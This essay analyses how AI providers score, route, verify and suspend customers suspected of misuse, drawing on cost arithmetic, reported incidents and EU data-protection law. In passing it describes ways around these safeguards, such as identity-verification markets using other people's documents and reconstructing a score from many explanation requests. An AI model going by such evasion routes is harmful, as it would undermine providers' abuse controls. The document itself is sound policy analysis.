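Let $p$ be the chance that an account belongs to a misuser, $C$ the cost of acting against an innocent customer, and $L$ the loss averted by acting against a misuser. On average, acting saves $pL$ and costs $(1-p)C$, so it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a misuser would do $50,000 of damage, and a ban would prevent all of it but cost an innocent customer $500. A ban is then worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 1%. An identity check would cost an innocent customer only $5 in time and annoyance, but would prevent just a tenth of the damage because most misusers would get past it. The check is then worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 0.1%.

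In the earlier example, about 0.9% of the flagged accounts were misusers, which justifies the check but not the ban. The score flagged 111 innocent accounts for each misuser. Banning them would cost honest customers about $55,500 to prevent $50,000 of damage, while checking them would cost $555 to prevent $5,000. A slightly higher estimate of the damage would justify the ban. But if half of the banned misusers came back with new accounts, the ban would prevent only $25,000 of damage, and $p$ would have to be above about 2% to justify it.

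The answer depends heavily on $L$. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Damage by one misuser | A ban needs $p$ above | A check needs $p$ above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 71% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |

If misuse would cause $200 of harm, the earlier figure for abuse of free credits, a provider should be fairly sure before it bans anyone. At $10 million, it should check every customer, because even an unflagged account in the example has a 1 in 99,000 chance of belonging to a misuser. At $1 billion, the rule would ban every customer regardless of score.

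A provider that can't estimate $L$ can instead work out how large it would have to be to justify a ban. Banning the flagged accounts is worthwhile if the average misuser among them would do more than $55,500 of damage. But suppose nine in ten of those misusers want free credits worth $200, and one in ten would do $1 million of damage. The average is then about $100,000, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the most harmful tenth.

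### Lower limits and weaker models

To calculate expected loss, lenders split the amount they would lose in a default into two parts:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability of default} \times \text{share lost} \times \text{amount owed}$$

If a borrower with a $5,000 limit has a 10% chance of default, and the lender would lose 60% of the money, the expected loss is $300. Cutting the limit to $1,000 reduces it to $60, even though the borrower is no more likely to pay.

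Limiting usage works for free credits, where a provider can reduce the allowance from $200 to $50 and lose a quarter as much to each fraudster. It works badly for weapons, because a few dozen answers could be enough to cause harm. In that case, the ability of the model that answers limits the damage.

Anthropic took this approach to biology when it launched its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it initially blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In terms of the rule, $L$ was too large for the company to rely on judging customers, so it chose an action with a low $C$ and applied it to nearly everyone who asked about biology.

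Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this routing works on two later models. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag a request to Opus 5.5 for hacking help, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The customer gets a notice of the switch and doesn't have to provide any evidence. API customers have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, their flagged requests get a refusal.

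The classifiers assess requests, but Anthropic also seems to consider the customer. It lists "factoring in a range of account trust signals" among the ways it is trying to block fewer legitimate requests. This sounds like a simple customer score, used here so that trusted accounts have fewer legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic doesn't say what the signals are or how much they count.

OpenAI's use of account records is clearer. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises the company's documentation for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI sends a single suspicious request to a weaker model, but after repeated flags it can send all of the account's requests there, including harmless ones.

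On the API, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds. If a company attaches safety identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only the end user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The identifiers lower $C$ because fewer innocent people lose access over one person's requests.

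Customers can't contest a downgrade they don't notice. In February 2026, a paying Codex user reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the switch was visible only in the software's logs. Anthropic also initially hid Fable 5's safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models, then made them visible in June. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. The company said hidden ones had let it launch sooner and target requests more narrowly.

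### Proving who you are

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check the identity of some customers. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, customers may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. An individual has to photograph an original government ID, such as a passport, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation also has to provide its legal name, address and registration number. Customers who pass can continue but may still be banned later.

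Anthropic doesn't publish which usage signals lead to an identity check, although press reports mention activity that looks fraudulent. According to Okta, Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then said it would remove the system because it had developed other detection methods.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires much more. Customers apply to it themselves, often because the safeguards have blocked their security work. *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers.

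| Tier | Work it unlocks | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, and a description of their security work | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | The same, plus evidence of expertise, staff background checks and stricter account security | Two weeks, currently longer |
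| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and why the Red Team tier isn't enough | None; the US government takes part |

Individuals can apply only for the first tier. The other two are for organisations, with at most 75 approved users in the second tier and 25 in the third. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent client reference or redacted report. This resembles a lender asking a borrower with no credit history for payslips.

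No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. In an email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) said that it blocks ransomware development whatever the customer's status. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

OpenAI's counterpart, originally Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. OpenAI asks individuals for an eligible plan, proof of identity, extra account security and hardware security keys. Large companies may go through a separate review. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces the blocks on defensive work with a general model, and Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval, gives access to a specialist cybersecurity model. Approval covers a particular person or service, project and model, so a customer can't extend it to the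 rest of the company.

Neither company lists past usage among its requirements for applicants. Both treat verification as a reason to give a customer more access, and both keep monitoring how the customer uses it. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though some organisations are exempt, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's safeguards can still block an approved customer's request.

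### The cost of a wrongful suspension

The $500 in the example could be far too low for a company. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a fintech company. Tom's Hardware reports that the suspension was apparently a false positive and that the company could appeal only through a Google Form. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records that employees lost access to important workflows and data until Anthropic restored the accounts.

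If 60 employees each lost $300 of work, the mistake would cost $18,000. With the same $50,000 of damage at stake, a provider should suspend the company only if $p$ is above 26%. A provider should therefore demand more evidence before suspending a whole organisation, and where possible suspend only the user who caused the flag. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme gives an unconfirmed account of a similar suspension at an agricultural technology company. About 70 people reportedly each received an email with a link to appeal individually, and learned that Anthropic had suspended everyone only by talking to each other.

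Identity checks can also go wrong and do far more than $5 worth of harm. In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a man who said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand and had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. People in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One of them published a letter saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter didn't identify the signals.

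Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that there is no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans, and that Anthropic hadn't publicly addressed the complaints. The letter's authenticity is also unconfirmed.

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's regional rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered there, and those companies' employees anywhere in the world. They also exclude companies in which people or organisations from such countries hold a controlling stake. The rules don't mention citizenship, so they would allow a Russian in New Zealand to use Claude while working for a local employer, but not while working remotely for a Moscow company.

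Some of the month's other bans fit the rules. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported a wave of account blocks in Russia starting on 1 October. Those blocked included an executive at Yandex, a Russian technology company.

The passport holders may also have been under suspicion already, which would explain both the check and the ban. And people who passed with Russian passports had little reason to post about it. Meduza found that some users passed with Chinese passports, although China is also an unsupported country.

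Wrongful bans after a check can cancel its benefit, whatever their cause. In the earlier example, checking the flagged accounts is worthwhile only if it costs each innocent customer less than about $45 on average. If the check itself costs $5 and a wrongful ban costs $500, the provider can ban at most 8% of the innocent customers it checks before checking stops being worthwhile.

### How often the safeguards flag the wrong thing

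The best measurement of over-flagging comes from Fable 5's biology safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and found in testing that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The new version was still meant to catch harmful requests and professional research that could be used for harm. If it catches all the requests it should, at most about 15% of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic needed to redirect, and some of those would have come from honest researchers.

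The original blocks affected a minority of customers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. But the blocks were concentrated in certain subjects, so a biologist's experience of the model would have been very different from the average customer's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in an independent test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked roughly four questions in ten.

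Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, including those about biology, because its false positive rates are lowest for those categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which implies that it wrongly blocks a larger share of them. The company hasn't published the rates. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards are still being calibrated and expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but it gives no figure either.

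These are errors in judging requests. A fallback usually gives a customer one weaker answer, so even a high error rate may be tolerable. The same error rate would be much worse in a score used to suspend accounts.

### What an appeal can repair

Customers' options after a mistake depend on which system made it. A banned Claude user can fill in a form asking Anthropic's safeguards team to investigate. About one in ten appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026. According to Meduza, a user who posted on X about his ban could not restore his account through an appeal. An approved member of the Cyber Verification Program can report a wrongly blocked request through a separate form, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

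API customers who lose access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models can contact support rather than wait out the seven-day restriction. Applicants to Daybreak have less recourse. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they can't retry or appeal verification, and support staff can't override or explain a result. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing Persona's identity check and then being refused by OpenAI. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person instantly.

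OpenAI has also made mistakes in the other direction. After finding a fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the people affected, apologised and invited them to reapply, though reapplying didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

Faster appeals would also let a provider act on weaker evidence. Suppose a wrongful ban costs a customer $50 a day. If an appeal takes ten days, the ban costs $500 and is justified only if $p$ is above 1%. If it takes one day, the ban costs $50 and $p$ only has to be above 0.1%, so the score with 0.9% precision would justify it. This assumes that honest customers appeal and that the reviewers can recognise them. The argument fails if misusers also win their appeals, or if the provider has no more evidence at the appeal than when it issued the ban.

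### If everyone proved who they were

A provider could try to avoid scoring by verifying every customer's identity. Much of the misuse in the distillation networks depended on cheap, disposable accounts. If each account needed a different real person, 20,000 accounts would be hard to open and a ban would be hard to escape. Tiers of access would further reduce the need for scoring, because most customers could not use the most dangerous capabilities and the provider could concentrate on the few who could.

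Stopping bulk fraud may not require checking identity documents. Okta, which sells passkey technology, recommends that AI companies require passkeys at sign-up. Passkeys are login credentials tied to a physical device, which makes them hard to create in bulk, and Okta hasn't seen one used in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. The argument is plausible for fraudsters who need thousands of accounts, but Okta concedes that requiring passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening a single account.

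A real identity document may not belong to the person using the account. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that sellers in Russia now verify Claude accounts with the documents of people from other former Soviet countries. The article's only source is a Telegram channel, so the evidence is weak, but similar markets already exist for phone numbers and bank accounts.

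Stolen accounts are also a problem, because the identity check covered the owner and not the person now using the account. To limit this, the Cyber Verification Program requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, its Defense tier won't allow long-lived keys.

The stronger objection is that people can misuse a model under their own names. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases broke its regional rules, but a scientist doing the same work in a supported country could pass an identity check and might have excellent credentials. OpenAI evidently doesn't think verification is enough, since trusted users must still follow its usage policies.

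Verification could make scoring more useful. Suppose 10,000 customers pass the checks for a cybersecurity tier, and ten of them are misusers. That rate, one in 1,000, is ten times the rate in the earlier example; it is higher because people who want to attack computers have a particular reason to apply. A score that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would produce about 109 flags, of which 8% would be correct. Investigators could review all the flags in about 55 hours.

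But the honest customers in this group are penetration testers and malware analysts, whose usage looks much more like an attacker's than an ordinary customer's does. If the score wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, its precision would fall back to 0.9%.

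## The SCHUFA ruling, consent and the data a provider may use

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. The woman, OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

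The dispute led to the main European ruling on scores, the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. This article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision or only preparation for the bank's.

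The Court of Justice held that the score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

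An AI provider that scores and suspends its own customers doesn't create this gap, because one company does both. The ruling would matter more if the score came from outside the provider. If several providers set up a joint body to rate customers, and each provider suspended nearly everyone with a bad rating, the joint body couldn't say that it only supplied information.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

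A provider can stay outside Article 22 by having a person decide, but that person has to do more than approve the automated result. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions that significantly affected the drivers.

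How often reviewers agree with a score is a poor guide to whether they are making the decisions themselves. Reviewers of the score with 0.9% precision would clear 99 accounts in every 100, so they clearly wouldn't be following it. With a score as precise as Facebook's, staff who suspended 97% of the flagged accounts might have examined each one carefully or might have routinely approved suspensions without checking. A provider could find out by adding some low-scoring accounts to the queue without telling the reviewers. If they suspended most of those too, they were deferring to the score rather than judging the accounts themselves.

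### Three exceptions, and how badly they fit

Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

Consent suits lending, where a borrower can agree to an automated check to get a loan. It is nearly useless against misuse, because the people the provider most wants to score can refuse or withdraw it. If the provider turns away everyone who refuses, it is doubtful that the others consented freely, which the GDPR requires.

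Legal authorisation looks more promising. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions automated decisions to prevent fraud and to keep a service secure and reliable. But a recital can't authorise anything by itself. The exception applies only if a law permits the decision and includes safeguards.

Germany had a law of roughly this kind when the Court ruled. It covered any probability of a person's future behaviour that a company uses to decide whether to start, carry out or end a contract, so its wording would include a misuse score. Companies had to use data that were "demonstrably relevant", on the basis of a recognised statistical method. An AI provider with five confirmed cases would struggle to show that its data were relevant. The Wiesbaden court also doubted that the German law was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

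That leaves necessity for the contract, and the argument for it depends on volume. Reviewing all of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026 before they took effect, at half an hour each, would have taken 5.7 million hours, or the work of about 6,300 people for those six months. A provider can fairly say that it couldn't run the service without automatic bans for throwaway accounts, but it can't say the same of the 5,000 accounts that a sharper score might flag for grave misuse, because a team could read those files.

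The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, wanted automated decisions allowed only when necessary.

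Member states seem to have agreed with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been removed from the first text the governments discussed. A later version restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Court's reading of Article 22 stands for now.

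### Scoring without consent

Article 22 covers decisions. Calculating a score also needs a legal basis, even if no decision follows, but the GDPR offers more options for this. One is legitimate interest, which lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a genuine reason and needs the data for it, and if the person's interests don't outweigh that reason. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest.

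So a provider can probably score accounts without asking for consent, as long as it uses the scores only to decide which accounts to investigate. It can't use legitimate interest to justify an automatic ban that significantly affects somebody, because legitimate interest isn't one of the three exceptions. The arithmetic of rare misuse leads to a similar conclusion.

The balance also depends on how much the data reveals about people's private lives. The questions a hundred thousand people typed into a health app reveal a great deal, far more than a customer's record of failed payments. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring the training of models, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology.

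Pretraining makes the balance harder to strike. A provider that pretrained a score on millions of ordinary customers' histories, as Ant did, would be using records it had collected for billing to look for criminals. The GDPR forbids using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Preventing fraud is probably compatible with billing, but learning which habits go with planning a poisoning is less clearly compatible.

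Identity checks raise a separate problem because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify somebody, as when it compares a selfie with a passport photo. Any automated decision based on such data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would add another legal basis for using biometrics to confirm a claimed identity, but companies should prefer methods without biometrics where possible. The passkeys that Okta recommends might be one such method for stopping bulk sign-ups.

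### How serious a suspension is

Article 22 applies only if a decision has a significant enough effect on the person. A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), suggests that the effect doesn't have to be large. An Austrian phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the explanation she could demand and treated Article 22's protections as applying to her case, but it didn't rule on whether losing such a contract is a significant effect.

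Suspending a freelance programmer who depends on an AI model for work would surely count, as deactivation did for the Uber drivers, but sending a single request to a weaker model almost certainly wouldn't. The account-wide downgrades that OpenAI can impose fall between the two, and no court seems to have ruled on one.

Companies get much less protection, because the GDPR covers only people. Article 22 gives rights to a self-employed programmer who trades under her own name, but not to a business with 60 employees, however much money the business loses when a provider wrongly suspends it. The employees could argue that the provider had also judged them personally, which is plausible if the score used individual logins and weak if it used only the company's total traffic.

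A separate EU regulation requires online marketplaces and app stores to give businesses reasons for a suspension. It wouldn't help customers of most model APIs, which aren't marketplaces, and the digital omnibus would repeal parts of it.

US credit law gives businesses more rights. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days and either give specific reasons for a refusal or explain how to ask for them. It may not just say that the applicant's score was too low. Small companies get much the same notice as individuals, and larger ones can request the reasons in writing. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and, where it used a score, to disclose the score and the main factors behind it.

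| Customer | Automatically refused a loan | Automatically suspended by an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Individual in the EU | Explanation and human review | The same, if the effect is significant |
| Company in the EU | Nothing under the GDPR | Nothing under the GDPR |
| Individual in the US | Specific reasons | No general federal right to reasons |
| Company in the US | Specific reasons, sometimes only on request | No general federal right to reasons |

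### What counts as an explanation

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. According to the Austrian court, that information suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. A court-appointed expert proposed that the company hand over her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

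The Court of Justice held that the company must describe in plain language which data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complex formula doesn't count as an explanation, because most people couldn't use it to contest the result. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

This could work for misuse with a simple points score. In an example with invented numbers, the provider suspends any account with 50 points or more.

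| Factor | Suspended customer | Typical customer just under the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card also used by a banned account | 40 | 8 |
| New account | 20 | 12 |
| Sign-in from a new country | 15 | 12 |
| Failed payments | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 80 | 49 |

US lenders can find their reasons for refusing an applicant by checking where the applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed. Here the biggest gap is the card, at 32 points, followed by the age of the account, at eight. The European explanation would be that the customer would have had 40 points and kept the account without the match on the card.

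An honest customer can respond to that, for example by explaining that the card belongs to an employer who also paid for a colleague's account. The Russian passport holders' letter about "a large number of signals" gave its recipient nothing to answer. If an EU customer received such a letter after an automated ban, it would almost certainly not meet the duty to explain that comes with Article 22. But that letter also said that staff had reviewed the evidence, and a genuine review would take the decision outside Article 22, so the duty would not apply.

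A distiller could learn from the same explanation to use a new payment card. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. The Court held that a company can't refuse all information on that ground. The company has to show the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much to disclose. The weights in a misuse score could well qualify as a trade secret, since they lose their value once misusers know them.

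Somebody with 5,000 accounts could still request 5,000 explanations and use them to reconstruct the score. The Council's June draft would let companies refuse requests if they can show abusive intent. One of its examples is a person who makes a request hoping it will be refused, so that they can claim compensation. Probing a fraud score seems at least as abusive, but a provider would first have to show that the requests came from the same person.

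### The AI Act's two provisions

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A score that flags stolen cards and abused credits would probably fall within that exemption. A score that flags weapons work or illicit distillation doesn't measure creditworthiness, and nothing else on the high-risk list obviously covers it when a company uses it to protect its own service. Oddly, an automated credit check for a $30 phone plan therefore faces stricter rules than a score that could cut a programmer off from an AI model.

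These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators agreed on 6 May 2026 to change the high-risk obligations. The Council approved the deal in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

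The other provision, Article 5(1)(d), bans using an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human's assessment when objective, verifiable facts already link the person to a crime.

Read literally, this could cover a score that predicts from usage patterns alone that a customer will help build a weapon. It wouldn't cover a prediction that a customer will breach the terms of service, since a breach such as using a VPN or distilling a model isn't necessarily a crime. A classifier flag on a request for nerve agent instructions is also much closer to an objective fact than an unusual daily pattern of use.

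The Commission's non-binding February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices narrow the ban for private companies. They say it can apply when a company acts for the police or when the law obliges it to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks must for money laundering. It doesn't apply when a company profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests and any prediction of crime is incidental. Most misuse scores today would fit that description. If governments similarly required AI providers to screen customers for weapons offences, the ban would become more relevant, and a score based on telemetry alone would be the riskiest kind to use.

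### Whose data it is

A borrower who gives a lender data gets a chance at a loan. The phone score could help people without a credit history get loans they would otherwise be refused. An honest API customer already has access, so for them a misuse score mostly adds a risk of losing it. Some providers give trusted accounts fewer blocks, but this is a smaller benefit than a loan.

Under the GDPR, a customer is usually the "controller" of its app's end users' data, meaning that it decides why and how to use them. The provider is a "processor", which handles the data on the customer's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It must also inform the people concerned, even though it got the data from somebody else.

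Providers can partly deal with this in their contracts by reserving the right to monitor for abuse and requiring customers to tell their users about the monitoring. Scoring a whole account from its usage totals raises few difficulties. Scoring each end user, using OpenAI's scrambled safety identifiers, would be fairer to the account's other users but would profile individuals who have never dealt with the provider.

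The Commission's omnibus proposal would have weakened these people's position by narrowing the definition of personal data. Information about an identifiable person would not necessarily have been personal data for every company that held it. A provider could have argued that it couldn't identify anyone from the scrambled codes, and that the GDPR therefore didn't protect the people behind them. According to White, member states kept the existing definition and proposed standards for coded data instead.

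### What deleted records take away

The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, but a score has to be trained on old records. If evidence of AI misuse arrived as quickly as Ant's fraud reports, a provider that kept logs for 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, would have already deleted the logs for 34 of every 100 cases by the time it confirmed them. A provider that kept logs for 90 days, as Google usually does, would have lost them for six. The missing cases would be those that had stayed hidden longest, which are the most important ones for training the score.

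A provider can keep more data about accounts it has already flagged. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy guidance allowed the company to keep flagged requests and answers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. From the third year on, it could therefore still have the scores that made an account look dangerous but not the requests and answers needed to check why.

European law may limit how long such a record can count against somebody. SCHUFA used to keep records of discharged bankruptcies for three years, under the credit bureaus' own code of conduct, although the public insolvency register deletes them after six months. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that private bureaus couldn't keep them longer than the register did. No public register of AI bans exists to set a limit, so a provider would have to justify its own retention period.

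Providers have almost nothing to examine for some customers. OpenAI offers approved customers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps their content out of its abuse logs, and zero data retention, which also stops it from storing the content elsewhere in the API. The provider still has the billing records, but, as in the chikungunya case, investigators can't read earlier requests or run a better classifier on them.

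This also distorts the training data. If investigators can't confirm misuse on zero-retention accounts, nearly all of those accounts will be labeled innocent. A score trained on them would rate large customers with special contracts as safe only because nobody could check them for misuse. The provider should leave these accounts out of the training data, or at least not label them innocent. Anthropic partly avoids the problem in its Cyber Verification Program, where most members have to allow retention.

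### The fingerprinting that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to find proxy services for the Chinese market, which shows how a signal can be useful and still hard to justify. Okta reports the system's purpose and planned removal, but not whether Anthropic had told users about it.

EU law would normally require the company to tell them. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent for reading information from a person's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and EU regulators apply this rule to fingerprinting. White reports that the governments' position on the omnibus would remove the consent requirement when the purpose is to secure the user's device. A system that protects the provider from its users doesn't clearly qualify for this exemption.

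A time zone is also a crude signal. China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, so relying on it alone would put many customers who are entitled to use the service under suspicion. German law restricted a similar shortcut in credit scoring. A company couldn't base a score on addresses alone, and it had to tell the person before using them at all.
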